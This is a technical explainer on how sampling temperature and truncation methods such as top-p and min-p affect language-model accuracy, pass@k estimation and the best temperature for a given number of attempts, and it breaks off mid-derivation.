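# Sampling temperature, pass@k and answer quality in base and trained language models

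## Sampling temperature, repeated attempts and pass@k

Sampling temperature is a number that controls how random a language model's text is. Most language models write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, picking each one at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. The same question can therefore get a different answer each time. The answers are similar at a low temperature, but raising it makes them vary more, and some of the differences are errors.

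Repeated attempts are most useful when a wrong answer does little harm and a right one is easy to recognise. For example, a programmer can ask for a hundred versions of a function and keep one that passes the tests. Researchers score this kind of use with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The measure became central to a dispute when Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that models trained with reinforcement learning have lower pass@k than their base models when k is large. This raises the question of whether training removes some ways of solving a problem or only makes them rare, and in the second case, whether a higher temperature would make them more frequent again.

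### From scores to a sampled token

At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and temperature enters as a divisor. In the form that Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, use, the probability of token i is

q_i = exp(u_i / T) / Σ_j exp(u_j / T)

where u_i is the token's logit, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary so that the probabilities add up to 1. At T = 1 the model's own probabilities come out unchanged. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0:

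| Temperature | Logit 2 | Logit 1 | Logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| T = 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| T = 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

As T rises from 0.5 to 1 to 2, the top token's probability falls from about 0.87 to 0.67 to 0.51, while the bottom token's grows more than tenfold. Temperature changes the odds between the three tokens but not their order. The odds of token i against token j are exp((u_i − u_j) / T), so the top token is 55 times as likely as the bottom one at T = 0.5, about 7 times at T = 1 and less than 3 times at T = 2. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, so a modest shift at every step can become a very large one over a thousand tokens.

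At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software instead picks the highest-scoring token every time. This is called greedy decoding, and it should give the same answer on every run, but with hosted models it often does not. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes most of this variation to server load. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a result, and on a typical server that order depends on how many requests it is processing together. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digits can change which one is picked, and the two texts diverge from there.

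Users of some current models cannot set the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests, and some values produce an error. According to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* documentation, that model ignores any custom value. Experimenters who want to vary T freely have to use other models, typically ones with downloadable weights.

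### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Temperature is rarely the only setting. Holtzman and colleagues found that text sampled from the full distribution of GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, drifted into incoherence. They blamed an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each of them improbable but together carrying enough probability to turn up regularly. Their remedy was nucleus sampling, now better known as top-p. It keeps the smallest set of most-probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, discards the rest, and rescales what is left so that it sums to 1. (This p is a setting of the sampler and has nothing to do with the success rate p that appears below.)

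In the toy vocabulary at T = 1, with a top-p threshold of 0.9, the probabilities of the first two tokens add up to 0.91, so the third is excluded. At T = 2 they add up to only 0.81, so the third token stays. Raising the temperature therefore also widens the set of permitted tokens if the temperature is applied before truncation. This order is typical, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), but not universal. If truncation comes first, the third token is already excluded, and T = 2 only makes the probabilities of the other two more equal. Because the order can differ, two papers that both report "T = 2, top-p 0.9" may have sampled from different distributions.

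Top-p sampling can also discard good tokens. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives the example of the prompt "My name", after which GPT-2 assigns "is" a probability of 0.96. With a threshold of 0.95, top-p keeps only "is", so "was" can never appear, no matter how many samples are drawn. This matters for studies of rare solutions because top-p gives a probability of exactly zero to some answers to which the model assigns a nonzero probability.

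Min-p sets its cut-off relative to the probability of the most likely token. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) multiply that probability by a base value, for which they suggest 0.05 to 0.1, and discard every token below the product. Their example is a sentence about rainbows in which the next word is "light" with 98.3 percent probability. At T = 3, "light" falls to 34.4 percent, while "sunlight" has 8.1 percent and "water" 3.4 percent. A base value of 0.1 puts the cut-off at 3.44 percent, so only "light" and "sunlight" are kept, and rescaling raises "light" to 80.9 percent. The rule implies that, when temperature is applied first, a token is kept if its logit is within T × ln(1/base) of the highest one. This permitted gap grows in proportion to the temperature but does not depend on how probability is distributed among the other tokens.

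The min-p mechanism is sound as described, but the claims that it gives better text than other samplers look weak. Nguyen and colleagues reported gains in quality and diversity. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalysed the same human ratings, a third of which the original analysis had left out. They found min-p ahead in only 1 of 12 comparisons after correcting for the number of tests. They also ran a sweep on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found no consistent advantage for min-p once every sampler had the same amount of tuning.

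### Success within k attempts

Fix a problem, a model and a temperature, and let the success rate p be the probability that one sampled answer is correct. Each attempt starts afresh, so the attempts are independent and all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Hence, for one problem,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

When p is small, it takes roughly 0.7/p attempts to have a 50% chance of at least one success, which is about 70 attempts when p is 0.01 and about 700 when p is 0.001. If p is zero, no number of attempts is enough.

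The measure became standard through Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who took it over from earlier work on turning pseudocode into code. Their paper introduced Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. (A unit test runs a program on a known input and checks the output.) Codex solved 28.8 percent of the problems with one sample each and 70.2 percent with a hundred. Three of the problems show where such gains come from. The single-sample success rates are those of Chen and colleagues, and the rest follows from the formula:

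| Success rate p | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over all its problems, as in the bottom row. As k grows, the easy problems stop raising the average, and most of the rise from 10 attempts to 100 comes from the problem that the model almost never solves. Putting the mean success rate into the formula does not give the correct average. Suppose one model has p = 0.5 on each of two problems, and another has p = 1 on the first and p = 0 on the second. Both score 0.5 at k = 1, but at k = 10 the first model scores 0.999 and the second still scores 0.5.

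In practice nobody knows p, and experimenters have to estimate pass@k from a finite number of samples. Suppose a model produces n answers to a problem, of which c are correct. Chen and colleagues use

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, there are 252 ways to pick five of the ten answers, and 56 of those picks miss both correct ones. The estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.778. The obvious shortcut is to put c/n = 0.2 in place of p, and it gives 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.672.

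The gap arises because the shortcut in effect draws its five answers from the ten with replacement, so it can waste an attempt by drawing the same answer twice. Five such draws contain only about 4.1 different answers on average. The estimator of Chen and colleagues draws without replacement. Any five of the ten samples are five independent attempts, and the estimator averages over all 252 possible sets of five, so its expected value is exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k.

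The unbiased estimate can be too high or too low in a single experiment, but it is right on average. An experimenter who sees two correct answers out of ten does not know the true success rate. If that rate is 0.2, the right answer is 0.672 and the estimate of 0.778 is too high. But if the ten-sample experiment is repeated many times on the same problem, c will be 0 or 1 in some runs and 3 or 4 in others. The unbiased estimates for those runs (0, 0.5, 0.917 and 0.976) average out with the rest to 0.672, whereas the shortcut averages 0.594. Chen and colleagues found that the shortcut's estimates remain too low even when the number of samples is more than five times k, so a model can seem to improve merely because it was sampled more.

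The unbiased estimator of pass@k can still be noisy. When the number of samples n equals k, it returns only 0 or 1 for each problem. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends drawing at least two to four times as many samples as the largest k. The error bars in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) are standard errors over problems, as is common. They reflect how much the problems differ from one another and don't measure how far the curve would move if the same model answered the same problems again.

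### What can be found and what a user receives

Pass@k assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer among the k attempts. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), a theoretical study, states this as a formal assumption of "perfect verification". A verifier is any program or rule that decides whether an answer is correct, such as a set of unit tests or a match with the known result, and a perfect one is always right. Some verifiers, such as proof checkers, come close. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so a pass@100 of 80 percent means that 80 percent of the theorems end up with a proof.

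Without a verifier, a user needs another way to choose among samples. Majority voting returns the most common final answer. It requires answers that can be tallied, and it fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. If 20 percent of samples give the right number and 35 percent agree on the same wrong one, drawing more samples makes majority voting more likely to return the wrong number, even though pass@20 is already 0.99. Best-of-n returns the answer that a judge scores highest, so its result depends on the judge, which is usually a reward model (a model trained to rate answers). Chen and colleagues compared selection methods on a version of Codex with further training. One sample per problem solved 37.7 percent of problems. Generating 100 samples and choosing the one to which the model gave the highest average token log-probability solved 44.5 percent, while using the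 unit tests to choose from the same 100 solved 77.5 percent.

Unit tests are imperfect too. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) ran programs that had passed the original HumanEval tests against a much more thorough set. Some failed, and weaker models produced these false positives at a higher rate. Resampling cannot fix this, because each new attempt is as likely as the last to be a wrong program that passes the tests. If a weak model's passing programs are correct less often than a strong model's single attempts, no number of attempts lets the weak model catch up. When false positives carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even if computation was free.

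In mathematics, too, an answer can match the known result by luck. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared pass@N with best-of-N on AIME, an American competition for school students. Pass@N was far higher under automatic marking, but marking by hand narrowed the gap considerably because many of the additional "correct" answers were false positives. Yue and colleagues state that they use pass@k to probe the limits of what a model can solve, not to assess its practical utility, and the results at large k are meaningful only as evidence of those limits.

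### Base models and the training that follows

A base model is the model from which a training run starts. Usually it has learned only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, so it can continue a document but has not been trained specifically to answer questions. However, a base model can also have had further training. In their experiments on code, Yue and colleagues compared reinforcement-trained models with starting models that had already learned to follow instructions.

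Supervised fine-tuning continues training on examples of good answers and raises the probability of those answers, token by token. Chen and colleagues made the 37.7 percent version of Codex this way, by fine-tuning on correctly implemented standalone functions.

Distillation fine-tunes a student model on answers from another, usually stronger, model. The student can learn methods it would hardly ever have produced by itself. Yue and colleagues regard this as a fundamental difference from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts.

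Preference training starts with people or another model judging which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model to predict those judgements, then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly to raise the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one.

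Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces judgement with a verifier. The model samples answers to a problem, the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The method scales well in mathematics and code because no human needs to label anything.

Findings about RLVR may not hold for preference training, and vice versa. Under RLVR, two correct solutions earn the same reward even if one looks odd, whereas in a preference comparison the odd one may lose because it is odd. Preference training also covers stories, advice and conversation, where no verifier exists. Many released models have gone through both kinds of training, so a loss of variety in such a model could come from either.

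### Solution modes

A solution mode is a distinct correct answer or a distinct method of reaching one. If a model is asked for a prime number between 10 and 20, the modes are 11, 13, 17 and 19. When only one answer is correct, the modes are the methods that lead to it. Chen and colleagues show eight programs that Codex wrote at T = 0.8 to test whether a number is prime. Three are correct. One tries every smaller number as a divisor, another tries only odd divisors up to the square root, and the third rules out divisibility by 2 and 3 and then tests divisors in pairs, beginning with 5 and 7.

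Mode collapse occurs when a model's probability becomes concentrated on a few of its solution modes. Pass@k does not measure this directly, since all three prime-testing programs pass the unit tests. A model that wrote the square-root version every time would score 1 on this problem at every k, even though it no longer produced the other two methods.

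## How temperature changes accuracy in a single attempt

For a single problem, pass@k depends only on k and the success rate p, which changes with the temperature T. The curve of p against T is the problem's temperature profile. Each combination of problem and model has its own profile.

In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured more than 6,000 of these profiles. They used four models with downloadable weights: Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-OSS 20B ("8B" means 8 billion parameters). The problems came from LiveCodeBench (programming), MATH-500 (mathematics) and Hi-ToM, a multiple-choice test about what story characters believe about each other's beliefs. For each problem, they typically drew 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2.

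### Two shapes of profile

Almost every profile had one of two shapes. Some started at p = 1 at T = 0 and fell towards zero as the temperature rose. Others started at p = 0, climbed to a single peak and then fell.

At T = 0 a model gives the same answer every time, apart from rounding effects in hosted models, so its probability p of answering a given problem correctly is either 1 or 0. At a very high temperature all tokens become about equally likely and the text turns to gibberish, so p approaches zero. If p has only one peak between these extremes, it can only fall when it starts at 1, and it must rise before falling when it starts at 0, unless the model never solves the problem at any temperature.

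Orly and colleagues smoothed their measurements with a fitting method that permits only one peak, so the published curves cannot show whether accuracy ever peaks at more than one temperature. They justify the choice by reporting that they saw no sign of two peaks, and that most of the few irregular profiles were hard to tell from sampling noise. A problem that can be solved in two ways could in principle have two peaks, if one approach worked best at a low temperature and the other at a high one.

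Many problems that a model fails at T = 0 have their peak only slightly above it. They are typically easy problems on which the greedy answer happens to be wrong, and a little randomness is enough to avoid it. Leaving out every problem that peaks at T = 0.1 or below, these were the average best temperatures on MATH-500, as moving averages over 30 problems of similar difficulty:

| Model | Easiest problems | Hardest problems |
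|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.14 | 0.99 |

The best temperature was higher for harder problems in three of the four models, but it varied about as much between models as between easy and hard problems. Both Qwen3 models ran with their thinking mode off, so they did not write out long reasoning before answering.

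### Why long answers break down at high temperature

Accuracy eventually falls in every case as temperature rises, mainly because errors compound. Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of being an error from which the answer never recovers. A 1,000-token answer then avoids such errors with probability 0.999^1000, or 37%. If the chance is 1% per token, the probability drops to 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. A 100-token answer would avoid them 37% of the time at the 1% rate, so accuracy falls at lower temperatures for long answers than for short ones.

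A small rise in temperature can produce a tenfold rise in the error rate. As a toy case, take a model that has one good token at every step and 50,000 bad ones, each with a logit 20 below that of the good token:

| Temperature | Chance of a bad token per step | 1,000-token answers left intact |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1.0 | 0.01% | 90% |
| T = 1.1 | 0.06% | 53% |
| T = 1.2 | 0.29% | 6% |
| T = 1.3 | 1.03% | 0.003% |

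Real models have several acceptable tokens at most steps and can recover from some bad ones, but their accuracy can drop just as suddenly. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 open models at T = 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. On MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions, six models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points from T = 0.7 to T = 1.3, while the other seven lost at most 10. La Rosa also tested three models over a range of temperatures up to T = 2.0, and accuracy collapsed even for the more robust ones.

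The fragile models lost accuracy mostly by failing to finish their answers. The share of answers that hit the token limit or never stated a result rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, while the share that finished with a wrong result did not rise. In three of the six models, the answers that finished at T = 1.3 were about as accurate as greedy answers to the same questions.

If errors compound over an answer, longer answers should fail at lower temperatures, and they did. The median answer at T = 0.7 had 398 tokens on MMLU-Pro and 212 on GSM8K's school problems, and all three models in the longer sweep collapsed at a lower temperature on MMLU-Pro. Truncation gives more direct evidence, because on each fragile model and task the best truncation sampler brought accuracy at T = 1.3 back to within six points of its level at T = 0.7. Improbable tokens must therefore have caused most of the loss.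 In models whose accuracy held, truncation did not improve accuracy at T = 0.7 or 1.0. La Rosa used only 50 questions per task, which is enough to detect a 38-point collapse but leaves the smaller losses uncertain.

### Why trained models often tolerate more heat

Training on good answers raises the probability of their tokens, which tends to widen the logit gap between those tokens and the rest of the vocabulary. Sampling at temperature T divides that gap by T. If training widened the gap in the toy case from 20 to 26, the model would have the same chance of sampling a bad token at T = 1.3 as it had at T = 1 before training, since 26/1.3 = 20. A base model also has more ways to fail while still writing coherent text, because it may continue a question with something other than an answer.

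Direct evidence for this argument is limited. In *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026), Grover compared three models on synthetic tasks. The two instruction-tuned models stayed as accurate as the temperature rose, while OLMoE, which never followed the required answer format, fell from 5.8% to 3.8%. The comparison supports only a weak conclusion because OLMoE's scores were so low and the three models differ in much besides their training.

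La Rosa's results for Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are a better-controlled comparison, because both models started from the same base model and then went through different training. As the temperature rose, Hermes lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro and Llama lost 38. So training affects how much accuracy a model loses at high temperatures, but it doesn't guarantee a small loss, since Llama had been instruction-tuned too. Yue and colleagues ran a cleaner test by sweeping the temperature on a base model and on versions trained from it. Some developers of reinforcement-trained models recommend unusually high temperatures, such as 1.4 for Polaris-4B-Preview, which was trained from Qwen3-4B.

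### Flat averages

Average accuracy often hardly changes over the range of temperatures people normally use. In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze and Guven (2024) asked nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, 100 multiple-choice questions, ten times each at temperatures from 0 to 1. No model showed a statistically significant change in accuracy. GPT-3.5, which they also ran at higher temperatures, lost accuracy rapidly above T = 1 and reached zero at about 1.6. Renze and Guven recommended T = 0 for problem solving because it made results easier to reproduce without lowering accuracy.

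More recent models can be just as insensitive to temperature when recalling facts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compares T = 0 with T = 1 on 1,094 questions for Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 4. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point in every model.

A flat average is compatible with large changes on individual problems. Take an easy problem that the model solves at T = 0 and a hard one that it fails:

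| Problem | p at T = 0 | p at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Hard | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At the higher temperature, the model loses one success in ten on the easy problem but gains some chance of solving the hard one, which it had no chance of solving before. Neither change is visible in the average. Renze and Guven found something similar in two of their ten subject exams, where success on individual problems differed significantly between temperatures although the overall averages were similar.

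Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) found the same pattern with far more samples in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*. They drew 1,024 answers per question from Qwen3-4B at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2. On each of the five benchmarks, average accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature, but the best temperature differed from question to question.

They also argue that some hard questions are solvable at one temperature and not at another, which is their case for mixing temperatures. Their worked example, a competition problem that asks for the number of zeros of sin(7π sin 5x) between 0 and 2π, does not establish this. The model solved it twice in 1,024 attempts at T = 0.7 and never at T = 0.9. But if the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, all 1,024 attempts would still fail about 14% of the time. With many hard questions and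 twelve temperatures, chance alone would produce a number of such cases.

### Why T = 0 suits reasoning models badly

The advice to use T = 0 works less well for reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before they answer. At low temperatures, these models often repeat the same text until they hit the token limit. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, sampled open reasoning models on AIME problems at six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-gram (30 consecutive words or tokens) at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperatures and looped less as the temperature rose. Looping was most common in small models and on hard problems. At T = 0, the distilled model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest.

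They trace the loops to imperfect learning. Suppose a teacher model takes the correct next step of a proof 70% of the time and restates a known fact the other 30%. A student model that cannot tell the correct step from four plausible alternatives will spread the 70% over all five, which leaves 14% for each. Restating the fact, at 30%, is now the most likely move. Greedy decoding therefore restates it, reaches much the same choice and restates it again. As the repetition goes on, the model also assigns a higher probability to continuing it.

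Sampling at T = 1 gets the student out of the loop, since the student tries a new step 70% of the time. But the correct step still has a probability of only 14%, so it usually takes other steps first. Pipis and colleagues, who call temperature a stopgap, found the same pattern in OpenThinker3, whose answers remained much longer than its teacher's even at temperatures where looping had largely disappeared.

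Raising the temperature can reduce looping, which can lead to more correct answers. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test on a version of Qwen3-32B compressed to 2 bits per weight. When the temperature went from 0 to 0.6, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 65.0%, and the share of answers that hit the token limit fell from 26.2% to 13.2%. The 8B model, compressed in the same way, looped or ran out of tokens almost every time at both temperatures, and its accuracy stayed at 16 to 17%.

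Reasoning can reverse the effect of temperature on the same set of tasks. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) describes tests on engineering problems at twelve temperatures from 0 to 1. The accuracy of the two Gemma 4 models barely changed. The other models became less accurate as the temperature rose when they answered without reasoning, but GPT-OSS 20B became more accurate at higher temperatures when its reasoning effort was set to medium.

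### Recommended temperatures and noisy scores

Developers of reasoning models now generally recommend temperatures well above zero. DeepSeek used 0.6 to evaluate the models it distilled from R1. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics. Some Claude, Gemini and OpenAI models don't let users change the temperature. OpenAI's gpt-5-nano and gpt-5.2, for example, accept only 1.0, according to *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026). Mistral, by contrast, suggests 0.15 for its instruction-tuned models.

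Benchmark scores are so noisy that it is hard to measure how much accuracy a model would lose with a different setting. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models of 1.5B and 7B on three mathematics benchmarks. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved a model's score by up to 15 percentage points, and higher temperatures generally gave better but less stable results. Changing the top-p threshold moved the score by up to 8 points. But changing only the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, also moved scores by 5 to 15 points. The 2024 AIME set has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Running the same model on different computing clusters changed its score by up to 8 points.

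Small sweeps are therefore easy to overinterpret. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies of 31.4% at T = 0, 32.1% at both 0.4 and 0.7, and 29.5% at 1.0, and attributes the peak at the middle temperatures to useful exploration. Each figure comes from 156 answers, so the peak represents one more correct answer than at T = 0 and four more than at T = 1.0.

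Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging over at least ten seeds on small benchmarks and tuning the temperature separately for each model. The evaluations they collected from other papers used temperatures from 0 to 0.7, so some published gaps between models may partly reflect differences in temperature. Running every model at the same temperature would also be unfair, because it would favour models that do best near that value.

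## Why the best temperature depends on the number of attempts

The best temperature for a benchmark usually rises with the number of attempts. Chen and colleagues reported in 2021 that a Codex model with 679 million parameters had its highest pass@1 on HumanEval at T = 0.2 and its highest pass@100 at T = 0.8.

Döderlein, Khelladi and colleagues (2022), in *Piloting Copilot and Codex*, saw the same pattern in a later Codex model, code-davinci-002. They drew 100 programs per HumanEval problem at six temperatures from 0 to 1, without truncation, and also varied the prompt. One variant ended in an unfinished comment, "Complexity:", which the model completed before writing the program. These are its results at five of the temperatures:

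| Temperature | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 52.7% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| T = 0.2 | 50.0% | 72.5% | 86.0% |
| T = 0.4 | 46.5% | 78.0% | 91.5% |
| T = 0.6 | 43.0% | 81.9% | 97.0% |
| T = 1.0 | 22.9% | 70.7% | 96.3% |

At T = 0, a hundred attempts solve hardly more problems than one attempt, because nearly all hundred programs are the same. At T = 1.0, the model solves less than half as many problems on the first attempt as at T = 0, but far more within a hundred attempts. The best temperature in the table is 0 for one attempt and 0.6 for ten. For a hundred attempts, 0.6 and 1.0 are nearly tied, differing by one problem out of 164.

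### Choosing a temperature without an answer key

Such a sweep takes many samples and a set of problems with known answers. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, looked for a way to do without the answers. Their method, TURN, relies on entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

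where the sum runs over the tokens v. H is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely.

As the temperature rises, the average entropy of a model's answers grows slowly at first and then sharply. A higher temperature flattens the token probabilities, which would raise entropy even if the text stayed the same. To check how much of the sharp rise this explains, Du and colleagues made the model reproduce its greedy answer token by token and measured the entropy at higher temperatures. The entropy stayed low, so the sharp rise must come mostly from the text the model has written so far. After a few bad tokens, its next-token predictions become less certain.

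TURN looks for the highest temperature at which the text is still coherent. It samples answers at temperatures 0.1 apart, plots the logarithm of the average entropy against temperature, and picks the point where the curve starts to bend upwards. For pass@k it then adds 0.1, because in a search on mathematics problems, good temperatures were about 0.1 higher when one correct answer was enough than when the majority had to be right.

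Du and colleagues tested 13 models on 200 problems from MATH, using majority voting, and 13 on 100 short Python tasks from MBPP, using pass@k. With 128 samples per problem, the temperature TURN chose was in the near-optimal range for 12 of the 13 models on MATH and 11 of the 13 on MBPP. On average, it scored 0.3 percentage points below the best temperature in a full sweep on MATH and 0.6 points below on MBPP. The best single temperature for all models scored 0.8 points below on MATH (at T = 0.7) and 0.9 below on MBPP (at T = 0.9), so TURN's advantage over a sensible default was about 0.5 points on MATH and 0.3 on MBPP. A default of T = 0.1 did much worse, scoring 8.6 points below the best temperature on MATH and 22.5 below on MBPP.

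The best temperature also depended on training. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, it was lowest for the base model, higher for the instruction-tuned version and highest for a version fine-tuned on mathematics. When a base model and a trained model are run at the same temperature, one can therefore be further from its best temperature than the other.

### More attempts do not reward variety on a single problem

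Chen and colleagues attributed the rise in the best temperature to diversity, since a higher temperature gives more varied samples and only one has to be correct. This explanation fails for any single problem.

For a single problem, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability that one attempt succeeds. This rises with p at every k, so the temperature with the highest single-attempt success rate also has the highest pass@10 and pass@1,000, as Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in an appendix to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. Suppose p is 0.10 at T = 0.2 and 0.08 at T = 0.8. Pass@10 is then 0.65 at the lower temperature and 0.57 at the higher one. With a hundred attempts, both are above 0.999, and the lower temperature is still slightly ahead.

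Variety matters only if it changes the total probability of correct answers, because ten different wrong programs are no more useful than ten copies of one. If a higher temperature adds correct answers that were missing before, p rises, and the higher temperature is already better for a single attempt. For example, a model that always fails a problem at T = 0 but has p = 0.01 at T = 0.8 gains at every k. Its pass@1 rises from 0 to 0.01 and its pass@100 from 0 to 0.63.

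This argument assumes independent attempts, one temperature for all of them and a perfect verifier. It does not carry over to majority voting. Suppose that at a low temperature the right answer has probability 0.40 and one wrong answer has 0.45, while at a higher temperature the right answer has 0.30 and no wrong answer has more than 0.10. The low temperature is better for one sample, but with several hundred votes it usually returns the wrong answer, while the higher temperature almost always returns the right one. Du and colleagues used majority voting when they found that the best temperature on MATH rose with the number of samples and changed little beyond 32, so part of that rise may come from this effect of voting.

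### Large k shifts the weight to hard problems

If no single problem's best temperature changes with k, the benchmark's best temperature can change only because the benchmark averages over problems with different best temperatures. Some have their highest success rate near T = 0 and others well above it, as the temperature profiles in the previous section showed. The number of attempts affects how much each problem influences the benchmark's best temperature.

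A small change in a problem's success rate changes its pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. This multiplier depends strongly on how hard the problem is:

| Success rate p | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.9 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 9.1 | 37 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 9.9 | 91 |

With one attempt, a given change in p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, affects the expected score equally on every problem. With a hundred attempts, a drop in p from 0.5 to 0.4 has no measurable effect, because the model will almost certainly still solve the problem, while a rise from 0.010 to 0.011 increases the chance of solving it by more than three percentage points. A temperature that loses a fifth of the correct answers on easy problems and slightly improves the odds on hard ones is therefore a bad choice for k = 1 but can be a good one for k = 100.

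Slocum and colleagues saw this asymmetry when they trained a version of Mistral 7B with DPO and drew 128 answers to each of 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from MATH. They grouped the problems by difficulty. On easy and medium problems, T = 1 did best. On hard ones, a moderately higher temperature did worse than T = 1 with few samples but better with many. T = 1.2 was too high and did poorly in almost every case.

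Their second argument, that a higher temperature can help by making success rates vary more between problems, is wrong. They cite Jensen's inequality and the fact that the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k is concave in p, meaning that it flattens as p rises. Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, objects that the inequality implies the opposite: for a concave curve, spreading the success rates out around the same mean lowers the average pass@k or leaves it unchanged. This is why, of the two models in the first section with the same mean success rate, the one with equal rates on both problems did better at k = 10. A higher temperature helps at large k when it makes success rates more equal, by raising the low ones and lowering the high ones.

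The very hardest problems don't determine the best temperature either, despite their large multipliers. A problem with p = 0.00001 has a multiplier of almost 100 at k = 100, but doubling its success rate raises its pass@100 by only a tenth of a percentage point. To find which problems matter most, Orly and colleagues define a problem's hardness as the number of attempts that gives a 63% chance of success, which is about 1/p for hard problems. Raising p by 10% has roughly the same effect as making 10% more attempts, and extra attempts help most on problems whose hardness equals k, because much easier problems are already solved and much harder ones stay unsolved. The benefit stays above 37% of its maximum over a roughly twentyfold range of hardness. For k = 100, that range covers success rates from about 0.0016 to 0.031.

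As k grows, this window moves towards harder problems, and the benchmark's best temperature shifts to suit the problems inside it. Jeong cautions that problems outside the window can still determine the result if the benchmark has few problems with success rates near 1/k, or if temperature hardly affects those problems.

### When the optimum has to rise

Nothing so far guarantees that harder problems prefer higher temperatures. Jeong gives a condition under which the benchmark's optimum cannot fall as k grows. Take all problems that currently have success rate u, at temperature T, and define

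m_T(u) = (average of dp/dT over these problems) / u

m_T(u) is the average proportional change in p per unit of temperature, at temperature T, for problems with p = u. For example, m is 0.5 if problems with p = 0.02 gain 0.01 on average per unit of temperature, and −0.25 if problems with p = 0.8 lose 0.2. Jeong's condition requires that m_T(u) never increase with u at any temperature. This means that raising the temperature must help hard problems proportionally at least as much as easy ones, or hurt them proportionally no more.

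The proof is short. Let A_k(T) be the benchmark's pass@k at temperature T. Its slope is

A_k′(T) = k × average of [p (1 − p)^(k−1) × m_T(p)]

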